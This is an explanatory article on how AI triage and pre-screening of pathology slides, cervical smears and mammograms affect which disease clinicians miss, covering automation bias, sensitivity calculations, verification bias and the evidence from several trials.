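# What clinicians miss when they review only the cases an AI triage system flags

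## What the reader sees, and no longer sees, under AI triage

A triage system is software that sorts medical cases by likelihood of disease before a clinician reads them. When the cases are digitised pathology slides and the sorting determines which ones a pathologist will look at, this is called pre-screening. Slides that the system passes on as possibly abnormal are flagged cases, and slides that it clears as normal, which no human then reads, are withheld cases. Laboratories want pre-screening because it saves specialists' time, but they hesitate to use it because some of the withheld slides will contain disease.

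The idea is much older than current AI. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* (Bengtsson and Malm, 2014) dates the first proposals for automated cervical screening to about a decade after doctors generally accepted the Pap test. Engineers hoped for a machine that could clear a fair share of specimens as normal without human inspection and leave the rest for manual reading. The first commercial screening product won US approval in 1998. The idea reached mammography later, and much of what is known about reading only part of the material comes from these two fields, although their readers do rather different work from a pathologist's.

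### Three kinds of reading

A cervical cytology screener, or cytotechnologist, examines cells that a clinician has scraped from the cervix and put on a glass slide. The screener looks for nuclei that are larger and more irregular than normal, with coarser texture and less cytoplasm around them. A conventional smear holds a few hundred thousand cells, and covering them at low magnification takes around 1,000 fields of view. Bengtsson and Malm give an average of 5 to 10 minutes per slide. Even a screener who keeps to the recommended limit of 70 slides in a seven-hour day has to inspect about three fields a second. In many laboratories, a cytopathologist, a medical doctor, then confirms anything suspicious.

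Serious disease is rare among these slides. At four American laboratories, 0.4% to 1.1% of slides showed high-grade lesions or cancer, according to the product labelling for Cytyc's *ThinPrep Imaging System*, a computer-guided microscope for cervical slides. Some of the patients there had a recent abnormality, so the share in routine screening alone would probably be lower. Abnormal cells can also be rare within an abnormal slide. The review *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* reports an analysis in which 34 of 43 missed smears had fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 5 of 45 smears that screeners had correctly called abnormal.

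A screening radiologist looks at X-ray images of both breasts for masses, distorted tissue, small clusters of calcium and differences between the two sides. Most organised European programmes have two radiologists read each examination. If at least one reader calls it positive, a consensus or arbitration step usually follows, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*, a 2026 study from the Norwegian programme. Cancer is about as uncommon in breast screening as high-grade disease is in cytology. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) puts it at about 0.5% of screens in European programmes that invite women every two years.

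Pathologists usually examine a thin slice of tissue from a biopsy or an operation. The cells are still in place, so the pathologist can judge how they are arranged (the shape of glands, for instance, or whether abnormal cells have broken through into the tissue beneath) before looking at single cells. *Recent Application of Artificial Intelligence in Non-Gynecological Cancer Cytopathology* notes that a cytology slide has a much larger area to search than a tissue sample and must be searched cell by cell at higher magnification. Clinicians usually have a reason to remove tissue, so disease is more common in these samples than in a screening programme. How much more common depends heavily on the organ and on why the clinician took the sample, so no single figure applies across pathology as 0.5% does for mammography.

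Pre-screening needs a whole-slide image, which is a digital scan of the entire glass slide. A 25 by 50 millimetre smear scanned at 0.2 microns per pixel produces an image of 31 billion pixels. Whole-slide images can be of tissue or cells, but not all approved products cover both. A US clearance reproduced by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, covers a Philips system for tissue but excludes cytology, while the FDA reviewed Hologic's Genius system specifically for cervical slides.

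### The measures

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test or reader detects. If 50 women in a screening round have cancer and the readers pick out 40 of them, sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that the test or reader correctly calls normal. The Cytoanalyzer, an American machine that failed in the early 1960s, shows why pre-screening needs both. Clumps of blood cells and strands of mucus resembled malignant cells in its measurements, so it flagged every sample as suspicious. It withheld no diseased samples from readers, but its specificity was zero, so it saved them no work.

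Negative predictive value is the share of cases called normal that are free of disease. If a system clears 5,000 of 10,000 mammograms and 5 of the cleared ones contain cancer, its negative predictive value is 99.9%. But if there are 50 cancers in the 10,000, clearing half of the mammograms at random would miss about 25 of them and still give a negative predictive value of 99.5%. In a set of slides where 30% contain disease, clearing half at random would give 70%. Because the value depends on how common the disease is, a figure from a screening programme should not be applied to a pathology laboratory.

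CIN2+ means cervical intraepithelial neoplasia grade 2 or worse, the precancer that doctors normally treat. Doctors diagnose it from tissue, whereas "high-grade lesion" on a smear report is a judgement about loose cells. Studies count a woman whose smear looks high-grade, and whose biopsy then shows grade 3 disease, as one case of CIN2+. MAVARIC, an English trial of automated cervical screening that Wilkins, Flaifel and Brandler summarise in *Automation*, used CIN2+ as its measure of disease.

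An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. Interval cancers reveal much of what a screening programme missed, and they lower its measured sensitivity. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports figures from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported mammography. In the arm with ordinary double reading, radiologists detected 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.76 per 1,000 surfaced as interval cancers. Radiologists therefore detected 74% of the combined total, which agrees with the reported sensitivity of 73.8%.

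### Five ways to arrange the work

"AI triage" can mean at least five different things in practice. They differ in which of the software's scoring errors a human can still correct.

The mildest form of AI triage moves suspicious cases to the top of the worklist and changes nothing else. US regulation uses "triage" in this narrow sense for radiology software. Under the rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, the device neither marks a location in the image nor removes cases from the reading queue. A human can therefore still catch a problem in any case the software scored too low. A wrong score delays the reading, which may matter a good deal in a stroke and less in a screening mammogram. A reader who knows that the list is sorted also knows that the cases at the bottom have low scores.

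In a second arrangement, the software marks regions of the image for attention, and the clinician still reads the whole image. Here too, the clinician can still catch disease in any case, even where the software has left it unmarked, provided they keep searching outside the marks.

Selected-field reading goes further by limiting what the reader sees of each case. With the ThinPrep system, the screener sees 22 fields from each cervical slide and reads the whole slide only if one of them looks abnormal. A single recognisable abnormal cell in those fields is enough for the screener to catch the problem and read the rest, but if all the abnormal cells lie outside them, the screener correctly finds the fields normal and signs out a diseased slide as normal.

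Mammography offers a fourth possibility because it starts with two readers per examination. In MASAI the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, and Sossavi and colleagues stress that none went unread. The single radiologist can still find a cancer in a low-score examination, but there is no second radiologist to catch one that the first misses. The value of a second reader depends on how often both miss the same cancers. If each misses a fifth of cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. In reality both are more likely to miss a faint cancer, so the second reader adds less than this calculation suggests.

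The last arrangement is withholding, which a pathology department would adopt if its pathologists reviewed only flagged slides. In the mammography studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, systems of this kind cleared between 20% and 70% of examinations. In cytology, BD, which makes the FocalPoint system, advertises the option of skipping review for up to 25% of slides, those with the lowest risk. FocalPoint labels these slides "no further review". It can also present 10 selected fields for the remaining slides, so it combines two of the arrangements.

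Clinicians doing routine reads cannot catch a lesion in a case the system withholds. It comes to light only if the patient develops symptoms, the next screening round finds it, or someone pulls the case for an audit. In pathology, another slide may also lead to it, because a patient's biopsy often fills several. If the system flags one slide and the laboratory's rule is to open the whole set, the pathologist will see the others too. A laboratory that withholds slides individually loses this chance to catch a missed lesion.

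### Automation bias and the unopened case

Clinicians who work with software can make mistakes they would not have made alone. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, despite contrary evidence in the image. It can lead to omission errors, in which the reader misses something because the software did not mark it, and commission errors, in which the reader accepts a false mark or recommendation.

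An early aviation experiment showed that an aid can raise average performance and still make people worse on the events where it fails. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students carry out a simulated flight task, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it, although the aided group knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of six false instructions. Yet they scored better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. An overall accuracy figure alone would not show that the aid made students worse at catching the events it missed.

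The effect also appears in clinical software. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students simulated prescribing tasks, each containing one dangerous order. The students missed that order in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts and 77.8% of scenarios with faulty alerts. Each faulty scenario combined a missing alert for the dangerous drug with a false alert for a safe one, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from the missing alert alone.

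The causes of this behaviour are less settled than its name implies. Alberdi (2009) objects that the term "over-reliance" suggests a faulty attitude that training would cure, when several different mechanisms may be involved. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency, a related problem, affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. The most troubling claim for triage, which *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* repeats secondhand, is that the effect is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

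Automation bias can affect only the slides that someone reads. When disease is missed because the system withheld the case, or did not show the part that contained the disease, it is a machine miss. A reader miss is disease that was on the screen but that the reader failed to recognise, sometimes because of automation bias. Selected-field reading can produce either kind of miss on the same type of slide, depending on whether the abnormal cells lie in the fields shown.

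Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study had only ten readers and a test set deliberately rich in software errors, so it can't establish how large the effect is in daily practice. Even with the prompts, the readers found some of the cancers that the software had missed, whereas they would have found none of them if a triage system had withheld those examinations.

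A laboratory that switches from marking slides to withholding them will have fewer errors of omission, because its pathologists see fewer diseased slides that the software failed to mark. Patients are no safer if those slides are now archived unread. Training, a better display, or a rule that the pathologist reads each slide before consulting the software might reduce misses on the slides pathologists see, but only a better algorithm or a more cautious threshold can reduce the number of diseased slides withheld. To find out whether either has worked, someone has to read slides that the system cleared or follow the patients they came from.

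## Splitting the misses and choosing a study that can find them

Machine misses and reader misses combine into one figure, the sensitivity of the whole arrangement. It is a sum of two parts, one for the disease the system flags and one for the disease it does not:

overall sensitivity = (share of disease flagged × share of flagged disease the reader finds) + (share of disease not flagged × share of that disease the reader still finds)

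When the system withholds the cases it does not flag, the last factor is zero and the second part disappears.

In an invented example, 1,000 cases contain disease. The system flags 950 of them, and readers recognise 90% of those, or 855. If the laboratory archives the other 50 unread, readers have missed 95 cases, the system has missed 50, and sensitivity is 85.5%. If readers instead review those 50 without the software and recognise 70% of them, they find 35 more, for a total of 890.

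Withholding the 50 diseased cases therefore reduces detections by 35 in this example, because readers would have missed the other 15 anyway. To make up the difference, readers would have to find 93.7% of the flagged disease instead of 90%. Even perfect readers could find no more than 950 cases.

The same total can be calculated by starting with the 890 cases that readers find when they see everything. The system flags 855 of those (96.1%), and 89% multiplied by 96.1% is again 85.5%. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022) uses this version for a rule-out device, the radiology term for software that withholds cases. On three sets of mammograms, the device had a relative sensitivity of 99.6% to 100%, so the radiologists would have lost almost none of the cancers they had found. Its sensitivity for all cancers was lower when the follow-up was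 longer, because interval cancers were then counted. Relative sensitivity measures what a laboratory would lose compared with current practice, not how much disease the cleared cases contain.

### Verification bias

A laboratory that measures accuracy only on flagged cases cannot detect machine misses. In the example, it would count 855 detected cases out of 950 and report 90%. If the system flagged only 700 of the 1,000 and readers found 90% of those, they would detect 630. The true sensitivity would be 63%, but the laboratory would still report 90%.

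This is an extreme case of verification bias, the distortion that arises when nobody checks whether the cases called negative contain disease. Checking a few of them helps less than one might expect. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical programme that screens 500 people. Imaging is abnormal in 100, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have disease. Of the 400 with normal imaging, 40 have a biopsy anyway and 5 of them have disease. Among people with a biopsy, imaging found 50 of 55 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal images had a biopsy, so those 5 cases represent about 50. Three quarters of the people with abnormal images had one, so their 50 cases represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

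The correction is easy to compute, but it depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found 2 diseased patients instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study of self-collected swabs for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the reference examination, none of them was a false negative, and the study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One false negative would have lowered it to 70%. A laboratory auditing a good triage system has the same problem, because the system withholds very few diseased cases and a small audit may find one or none by chance.

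The standard correction also assumes that only the test result influenced which cases were checked. That would often be untrue in a pathology laboratory. Staff are most likely to pull a cleared slide when a clinician doubts the report, and disease is probably more common in those slides than in the rest. Checking a random sample of cleared slides avoids this problem.

A related distortion occurs when researchers check both groups but use a better test for the positives. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this inflates both sensitivity and specificity. In pathology, this would happen if an expert panel reviewed the flagged slides with extra stains while researchers relied on the original reports for the withheld slides.

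### Relative sensitivity from paired results

Nobody can biopsy tens of thousands of women with normal mammograms. Researchers can still compare two methods if both examine the same women and everyone with a positive result on either gets a full work-up. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, worked this way. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system read 55,581 examinations independently. An abnormal reading from any of the three sent the examination to a consensus discussion, which decided whether to recall the woman. The process found 269 cancers, which divide as follows:

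| | Radiologists positive | Radiologists negative |
|---|---|---|
| **AI positive** | 227 | 19 |
| **AI negative** | 23 | unknown |

The AI detected 227 + 19 = 246 cancers and the two radiologists detected 227 + 23 = 250. The relative sensitivity of AI alone is 246 divided by 250, or 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). The trial's acceptance limit was 0.85, so AI alone passed. A laboratory that adopted the same limit would accept losing up to 15 of every 100 cancers it now finds.

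The number of cancers that both methods missed is unknown, but it does not affect the ratio of their sensitivities. If both methods missed 31 cancers, there were 300 in all, and the sensitivities are 82.0% and 83.3%. If both missed 131, there were 400 in all, and the sensitivities drop to 61.5% and 62.5%. The ratio is 0.98 either way, because both sensitivities have the same denominator. Samuelson and Abbey (2016), in *Using Relative Statistics and Approximate Disease Prevalence to Compare Screening Tests*, credit this result to Schatzkin and others.

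The missing cell, which counts the cancers that neither AI nor radiologists found, can be large. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026) has a complete table for 454 cancers in South Korean patients, because doctors also used ultrasound, MRI and other examinations. AI and radiologists both found 205 cancers on the mammograms, AI alone found 66, radiologists alone found 38, and neither found 145. The true sensitivities were 59.7% for AI and 53.5% for the radiologists. Without the 145, they would have been 87.7% and 78.6%, although the ratio of AI's sensitivity to the radiologists' would still have been 1.12.

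Some researchers assume that the missing cell is nearly empty. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* makes this assumption for women who tested negative on three different tests, and therefore reports absolute sensitivities. The assumption is more plausible there because one of the tests looked for a virus rather than abnormal cells, whereas a pathologist and an algorithm that examine the same slide may well overlook the same disease.

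A ratio can also be close to 1 when AI misses some of the cancers that radiologists find but detects a similar number of others. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone would have lost 23 of the radiologists' 250 cancers and gained 19 others. Such an exchange matters more for triage, where a human has to confirm what the system flags. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the AI flagged, nobody would have read those with the 23 lost cancers, and the 19 others would have been found only if the radiologists had recognised them. Assuming that the radiologists still found the remaining 227, relative sensitivity would lie between 0.91 (227 out of 250) and 0.98 (246 out of 250). However, the AI flagged only 5.7% of examinations at the trial's threshold. A triage system would normally flag many more and lose fewer cancers.

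### What each design can find

To use the formula, we need to know how much disease the system withholds and how well people read the cases it flags. Most study designs measure one more easily than the other.

| Design | Disease the system would withhold | Reading under triage |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods on the same case, worse result acted on | Visible if the other method detects it | Not tested |
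| Before-and-after comparison | Mixed with other changes over time | Tested |
| Randomised trial with interval cancers | Visible later, if the trial withholds cases | Tested |
| Registry follow-up of archived cases | Visible once someone diagnoses it | Not tested |
| Laboratory study enriched with disease | Limited to the cases chosen | Tested under artificial conditions |

Acting on the worse of two results protects patients during the study, because a clinician will follow up disease that the software missed if the other reading was positive. MAVARIC used this paired design in cytology, with slides read both by hand and with automation. But because every patient receives both methods, researchers cannot attribute a later interval cancer to one of them. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also suspect that their trial underestimated the AI, since the consensus radiologists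 knew when the AI had flagged an examination in which two colleagues had found nothing.

A before-and-after comparison is the easiest study for a laboratory to run, but it is easy to misread. Suppose pathologists find 90 cancers in both the year before triage and the year after. If the slides contained 100 cancers in the first year and 110 in the second, sensitivity fell from 90% to 82% even though the count stayed the same. Referral patterns, staff and scanners may also change over the same period.

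Randomisation deals with this by giving both groups similar patients at the same time. If the arms are the same size, the ratio of cases detected in each estimates relative sensitivity. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) shows how this estimate can go wrong if people at higher risk drop out of one arm. Its example is a cervical screening trial in which more women withdrew from the arm where a clinician took the sample than from the arm where women took their own.

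A study that also counts interval cancers needs a very large number of participants. MASAI, the Swedish trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, had 53,043 women in the AI arm and 52,872 in the control arm, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, respectively. That is only about 175 interval cancers among nearly 106,000 women. Since at least one radiologist read every examination, the trial did not test withholding examinations from radiologists. Determining whether the software or the reader was at fault for an interval cancer requires going back to the examination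 and looking up its score.

Researchers can avoid the wait by running the software on old examinations that clinicians have already read in full, then checking a registry to see who was diagnosed with cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025) shows why they need to count both cancers detected at screening and interval cancers. The 70% of examinations with the lowest scores contained 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but 9.4% of all cancers once interval cancers were included.

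The length of follow-up also changes measured sensitivity. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025), the radiologists' sensitivity was 93% with 12 months of follow-up, 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48. It fell because the cancers counted in a short window are mostly those diagnosed after a radiologist recalled the woman, while a longer window also includes cancers that were invisible or absent when she had her mammogram. Researchers who report a single window should explain why they chose it.

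Archived readings can't show how people would have behaved if they had seen fewer cases. Many studies assume that they would have made the same decisions. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* that, under this assumption, sensitivity can only stay the same or fall, and specificity can only stay the same or rise. In the American data they re-analysed, sensitivity was 90.6% with no cases removed, 89.5% when the software removed 20% of cases, 82.7% at 50% and 75.9% at 70%.

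To judge whether such a trade is worthwhile, Fan and colleagues use an earlier estimate, inferred from how American radiologists work, that correctly identifying a woman with cancer is worth 162 times as much as correctly identifying one without. With cancer in 0.7% of examinations, one extra percentage point of specificity then makes up for a loss of about 0.88 points of sensitivity. Removing 30% of examinations raised specificity by 1.3 points and lowered sensitivity by 2.6, which is a net loss, though not a statistically significant one. The calculation doesn't count saved reading time. A pathology laboratory would need its own weight, because missed cancers and false alarms have different consequences there than in radiology.

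In a laboratory reader study, the organisers know the truth about every case and can include examples where the software is wrong, so these studies measure reader misses well. But because the organisers also choose the cases, the software may flag a different share of the disease in their set than it would in routine work. Readers also tend to recall more cases when they know that a set is rich in cancer, which radiologists call the laboratory effect.

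The most practical way for a pathology department to start is to run the software on archived slides that pathologists have already read in full, then have experts re-examine a random sample of the slides it would have cleared. This estimates how much disease the software would keep from pathologists' review. Measuring how well pathologists read the flagged slides requires a study in which they review only those slides.

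### Breast-level and lesion-level scoring

All these designs depend on what counts as a detection. Mammography software gives a score to each suspicious spot, and most studies use the highest as the score for the whole breast. If that score is above the threshold and the breast contains cancer, the study counts it as a detection, even if the high score belongs to healthy tissue several centimetres from the cancer.

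Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, measured the difference on 1,200 mammograms, one for each breast of 600 women. There were 328 cancers in 318 of the breasts. The cases came from quality-assurance tests that 1,258 British screening readers had taken. Lunit, whose software they tested, funded the work. A detection counted at lesion level only if the reader or the software marked the cancer itself and scored that mark high enough for recall.

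| | Breast level | Lesion level |
|---|---|---|
| **AI sensitivity** | 88.7% (282 of 318) | 87.5% (287 of 328) |
| **Average reader's sensitivity** | 87.5% (278 of 318) | 83.2% (273 of 328) |
| **AI area under the curve** | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| **Readers' mean area under the curve** | 0.878 | 0.851 |

The area under the curve summarises accuracy across all thresholds; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Both the AI and the readers did worse when they had to identify the correct location, and the readers' scores fell more than the AI's.

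Taib and colleagues found five breasts in which the software's scores did not match the locations of the cancers. The software would have recalled all five, although it failed to locate four of the eight cancers in them. In one breast, it did not mark an 8-millimetre cancer and gave its highest score, 47 out of 100, to another spot. In another, it scored the cancer at 7, below the recall threshold of 10, and gave 15 to an area behind the nipple that hardly any reader had marked. Some of the apparently misplaced marks could be cancers that nobody biopsied, so the count of errors is uncertain.

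Across the whole set, the software failed to locate only 13 of the 328 cancers. Readers also found these difficult, with a median error rate of 62.6%. If unflagged disease in practice were this hard to see, the 70% in the invented example would be too high, and withholding unflagged cases would lose fewer detections than the example suggests.

Misplaced marks seem to be much more common on cancers that radiologists missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), the software marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026), which covers women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, the software gave an intermediate or elevated score to 10 of 18 interval cancers, but it marked the cancer in 3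 of those 10 and a different region in the other 7. Both samples are small, but they are a reason to be cautious when a study claims that AI would have "detected" a certain share of interval cancers.

The right score for the formula depends on what the reader will see. If a flag sends the whole examination to a reader who searches all of it, that reader may still find a cancer when the software has marked the wrong place, so breast-level scoring is appropriate. If the reader sees only selected fields, or looks only at the areas the software marks, lesion-level scoring is better. Pathology has a similar problem with sets of slides. If the only slide the software flags contains no tumour, scoring by patient still counts the cancer as flagged, which is fair only if the pathologist then opens the whole set.

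## Checking the cytology evidence

Wilkins and colleagues report that in MAVARIC, reading with automation was 8% less sensitive for CIN2+ than reading by hand (relative sensitivity 0.92). Many other studies of automated cytology found no loss of sensitivity, and several found a gain. Some of these studies changed the slide preparation along with the reading, or relied on experts' opinion of the cells instead of biopsies. Others were too small to detect an 8% loss.

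### Machines that checked or archived smears

PAPNET, which Neuromedical Systems introduced in 1994, rechecked smears that a cytotechnologist had already called negative. A neural network picked out 128 cells or clusters that looked abnormal, and the laboratory received their images on digital tape for a cytotechnologist to review. AutoPap 300QC, which followed in 1995, was also meant to find false negatives, but it scored each slide as a whole, with higher scores for slides more likely to be abnormal.

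With both products, a person had already read the slide, so a lesion the machine missed left the patient no worse off. A study of this kind of second look can show how many additional lesions the machine finds, but not how many would be missed if the machine read the slides first.

AutoPap's successor, FocalPoint, does screen slides first, and laboratories can archive the ones it ranks lowest-risk without anyone reading them. US laboratory regulations require a second reading of at least 10% of the cervical cases that a cytotechnologist has called negative. That rule doesn't cover the archived slides, because no person has interpreted them.

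### The ThinPrep approval study

Cytyc compared two readings of the same slides from 9,550 women at four laboratories to get US approval for the ThinPrep Imaging System, which shows the screener 22 fields per slide. Cytotechnologists screened each slide by hand and, 48 days later, with the imager. Three independent cytopathologists then reviewed all 639 slides on which the two results differed by at least one grade, all 355 read as abnormal both times, and a random 5% (428) of those read as negative both times. The diagnosis that at least two of the three agreed on was treated as correct.

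The mildest abnormal grade is ASC-US (atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance), which covers changes too slight to classify. Low-grade and high-grade lesions are more severe grades.

| Panel's diagnosis | Sensitivity by hand | Sensitivity with the imager |
|---|---|---|
| **ASC-US or worse** | 75.6% | 82.0% |
| **Low-grade lesion or worse** | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| **High-grade lesion** | 72.5% (100 of 138) | 78.3% (108 of 138) |

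Only the gain for ASC-US or worse was statistically significant. For high-grade lesions and cancer together, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 12.6. These percentages count a high-grade slide as missed if the reader called it low-grade, even though that result would still have led to some follow-up. Readers called 6 of the 138 high-grade slides negative when screening by hand and 2 when using the imager, which is a more useful comparison for anyone worried about unread material.

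The result is good evidence that review of the 22 fields missed few slides that look high-grade to an expert. But the panel examined cells rather than tissue, and a smear can look high-grade in a woman without CIN2+ or only mildly abnormal in a woman who has it. MAVARIC counted biopsy-confirmed disease, so a gain in one study and a loss in the other do not necessarily conflict.

The panel sampled 428 of the 8,550 slides called negative twice and found no high-grade lesions. The true rate in that group could still be as high as 0.7%, or about 60 slides. Any high-grade lesions missed there would lower both of the table's sensitivities for such lesions. The imager also failed to process 7.1% of slides, mostly because of air bubbles, so cytotechnologists read those by hand.

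A smaller Cytyc test bears directly on machine misses. A cytotechnologist looked at only the 22 fields from each of 33 slides with cancer or its glandular precursor, some with as few as five cancer cells. In all 33 cases, the fields contained enough abnormal cells to trigger a full reading. However, the cytotechnologist had to count and classify every abnormal cell, which requires more care than routine screening. Finding no misses in 33 slides is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%.

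### The Australian comparison

*Accuracy of reading liquid based cytology slides using the ThinPrep Imager* (Davey, d'Assuncao and colleagues, 2007) did use biopsies, but it compared two reading methods on different slides. Clinicians made a conventional smear from each woman's sample, then rinsed the collecting instrument in liquid to make a second slide from what was left. A Sydney laboratory examined 55,164 such pairs. Cytologists read the smears by hand and the liquid-based slides with the imager, and nobody reading one slide knew the result of the other.

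The researchers looked for biopsy results where only one of the two slides had reached the threshold for referral.

| | Women | Biopsy results | CIN2+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the imager-read slide positive** | 550 | 380 | 133 |
| **Only the hand-read smear positive** | 294 | 210 | 62 |

The imager arm therefore found 71 more cases, or 1.29 per 1,000 women. Pathologists who know the smear result may read a biopsy differently, so one pathologist reread the available biopsies without knowing it. The imager arm still had more cases, 153 against 68.

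This is strong evidence for replacing hand-read conventional smears with imager-read liquid-based slides, but much weaker evidence about partial reading. Liquid preparation spreads the cells in a thin layer, and 1.8% of the imager-read slides were unsatisfactory, compared with 3.1% of the smears. The study had no arm in which the same liquid-based slides were read fully by hand, which might have found still more disease. MAVARIC's finding that reading with automation was less sensitive than reading by hand is therefore compatible with Davey and colleagues' finding that imager-read liquid-based slides perform better than conventional smears.

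Readers also called more of the imager slides positive (2.8% against 2.2%). A lower threshold for calling a slide abnormal would raise sensitivity with or without the imager. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because 35% of the extra biopsies on the imager side showed CIN2+, compared with 30% on the other side.

These figures can't be compared directly with MAVARIC's relative sensitivity of 0.92 because this study does not report one. Calculating it would require the number of CIN2+ cases that both methods found, and the researchers did not collect biopsies for those women. If both methods had found 300 other cases, the ratio would be 433 to 362, or 1.20. With 1,000 others, it would be 1.07.

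The 62 women whose disease only the smear revealed matter most for triage. Their abnormal cells may never have reached the second slide, may have lain outside the 22 fields, or may have been visible within them. *Effect of Thin Prep® imaging system on laboratory rate and relative sensitivity* (2013), a University of Rochester study, cites a comparison by Halford and colleagues that looked into this, and reports that in more than half of the slides missed there, the readers overlooked abnormal cells at the extreme edge of the fields they were shown.

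### Laboratories that switched over

Much of the enthusiasm for the imager comes from laboratories that compared their own results before and after buying it. The Rochester study lists several, including one that diagnosed 38% more high-grade lesions and another that diagnosed 24% more. In *Use of the ThinPrep® Imaging System*, Russell, Bonfiglio and colleagues give a good reason to distrust such figures. After the imager arrived, the share of slides reported as ASC-US rose from 4.09% to 6.52% at one laboratory and fell from 5.59% to 4.72% at another. The share of women with an ASC-US result who tested positive for HPV moved the opposite way, falling at the first laboratory and rising at the second. Readers had probably changed what they counted as atypical, for reasons that may have had little to do with the 22 fields.

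The Rochester laboratory avoided the problem because it had too few automated microscopes to read every slide with the imager. Over one year, its cytotechnologists read 23,111 slides with the imager and 47,380 by hand, choosing between the methods more or less at random. Relative sensitivity was 0.97 for slides reported as high-grade and 0.74 for those reported as ASC-H (atypical cells in which a high-grade lesion can't be excluded). The study concludes that the imager did not affect detection.

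I would not lean on that conclusion, since the study's own numbers are compatible with a loss.

 

The two categories together include 63 women with CIN2 or CIN3 from the imaged slides and 145 from the slides read by hand, a ratio of 0.89 after adjusting for the different totals. Because there are so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.66 to 1.20. Including the CIN2 and CIN3 that Russell and colleagues traced from ASC-US reports at the same laboratory in the same year raises the ratio to about 0.93. These results are at least as consistent with the loss found in MAVARIC as with no loss.

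### Reading the cleared slides in full

A more direct check is to take slides that a screener has cleared on 22 fields and read all of each one. Martin, Michael and colleagues (2014), in *Does total manual rescreening of negative pap tests*, did this with 3,340 slides. The full reading found abnormalities on 181 of them:

| Result of full reading | Slides |
|---|---|
| **ASC-US** | 147 |
| **Low-grade lesion** | 19 |
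| **Atypical glandular cells** | 9 |
| **ASC-H** | 6 |
| **High-grade lesion** | 0 |

Follow-up biopsies found one case of CIN2 among the women who had them. Martin and colleagues conclude that the system is highly accurate at excluding high-grade lesions and that full rescreening is unnecessary.

The reported false-negative rate of 5.4% (181 of 3,340) is the share of cleared slides that turned out to be abnormal, not the share of abnormal slides that the first reading missed. Calculating the second share would also require the number of abnormal slides that the first reading caught from the 22 fields.

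The absence of high-grade lesions is only somewhat reassuring. According to the Rochester study, about 0.7% of cervical slides are high-grade on average, which would be 23 in a group of this size. If partial reading missed 8% of them, the full reading should have found about two, but it would find none about 15% of the time by chance. The same cytotechnologist also did both readings, and someone who has just judged a slide normal may be slow to change their mind. Because the second reading covered the 22 fields as well as the rest of the slide, the totals don't separate machine misses from reader misses.

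### Workload limits and reading speed

Partial reading saves time, and laboratories are tempted to fill that time with more slides. Wilkins and colleagues describe the usual way of counting, in which an imaged slide with no abnormality in its fields counts as half a slide towards the daily limit, and one that needs a full reading counts as one and a half. The US limit is 100 slides a day, so a cytotechnologist could read 166 imaged slides a day if one in ten needed a full reading. Limits elsewhere are lower, at 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the UK.

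These figures are maximums, and under Cytyc's labelling the laboratory's technical supervisor should set a limit for each person. According to the labelling, nobody has proven the system safe or effective above the maximum workload.

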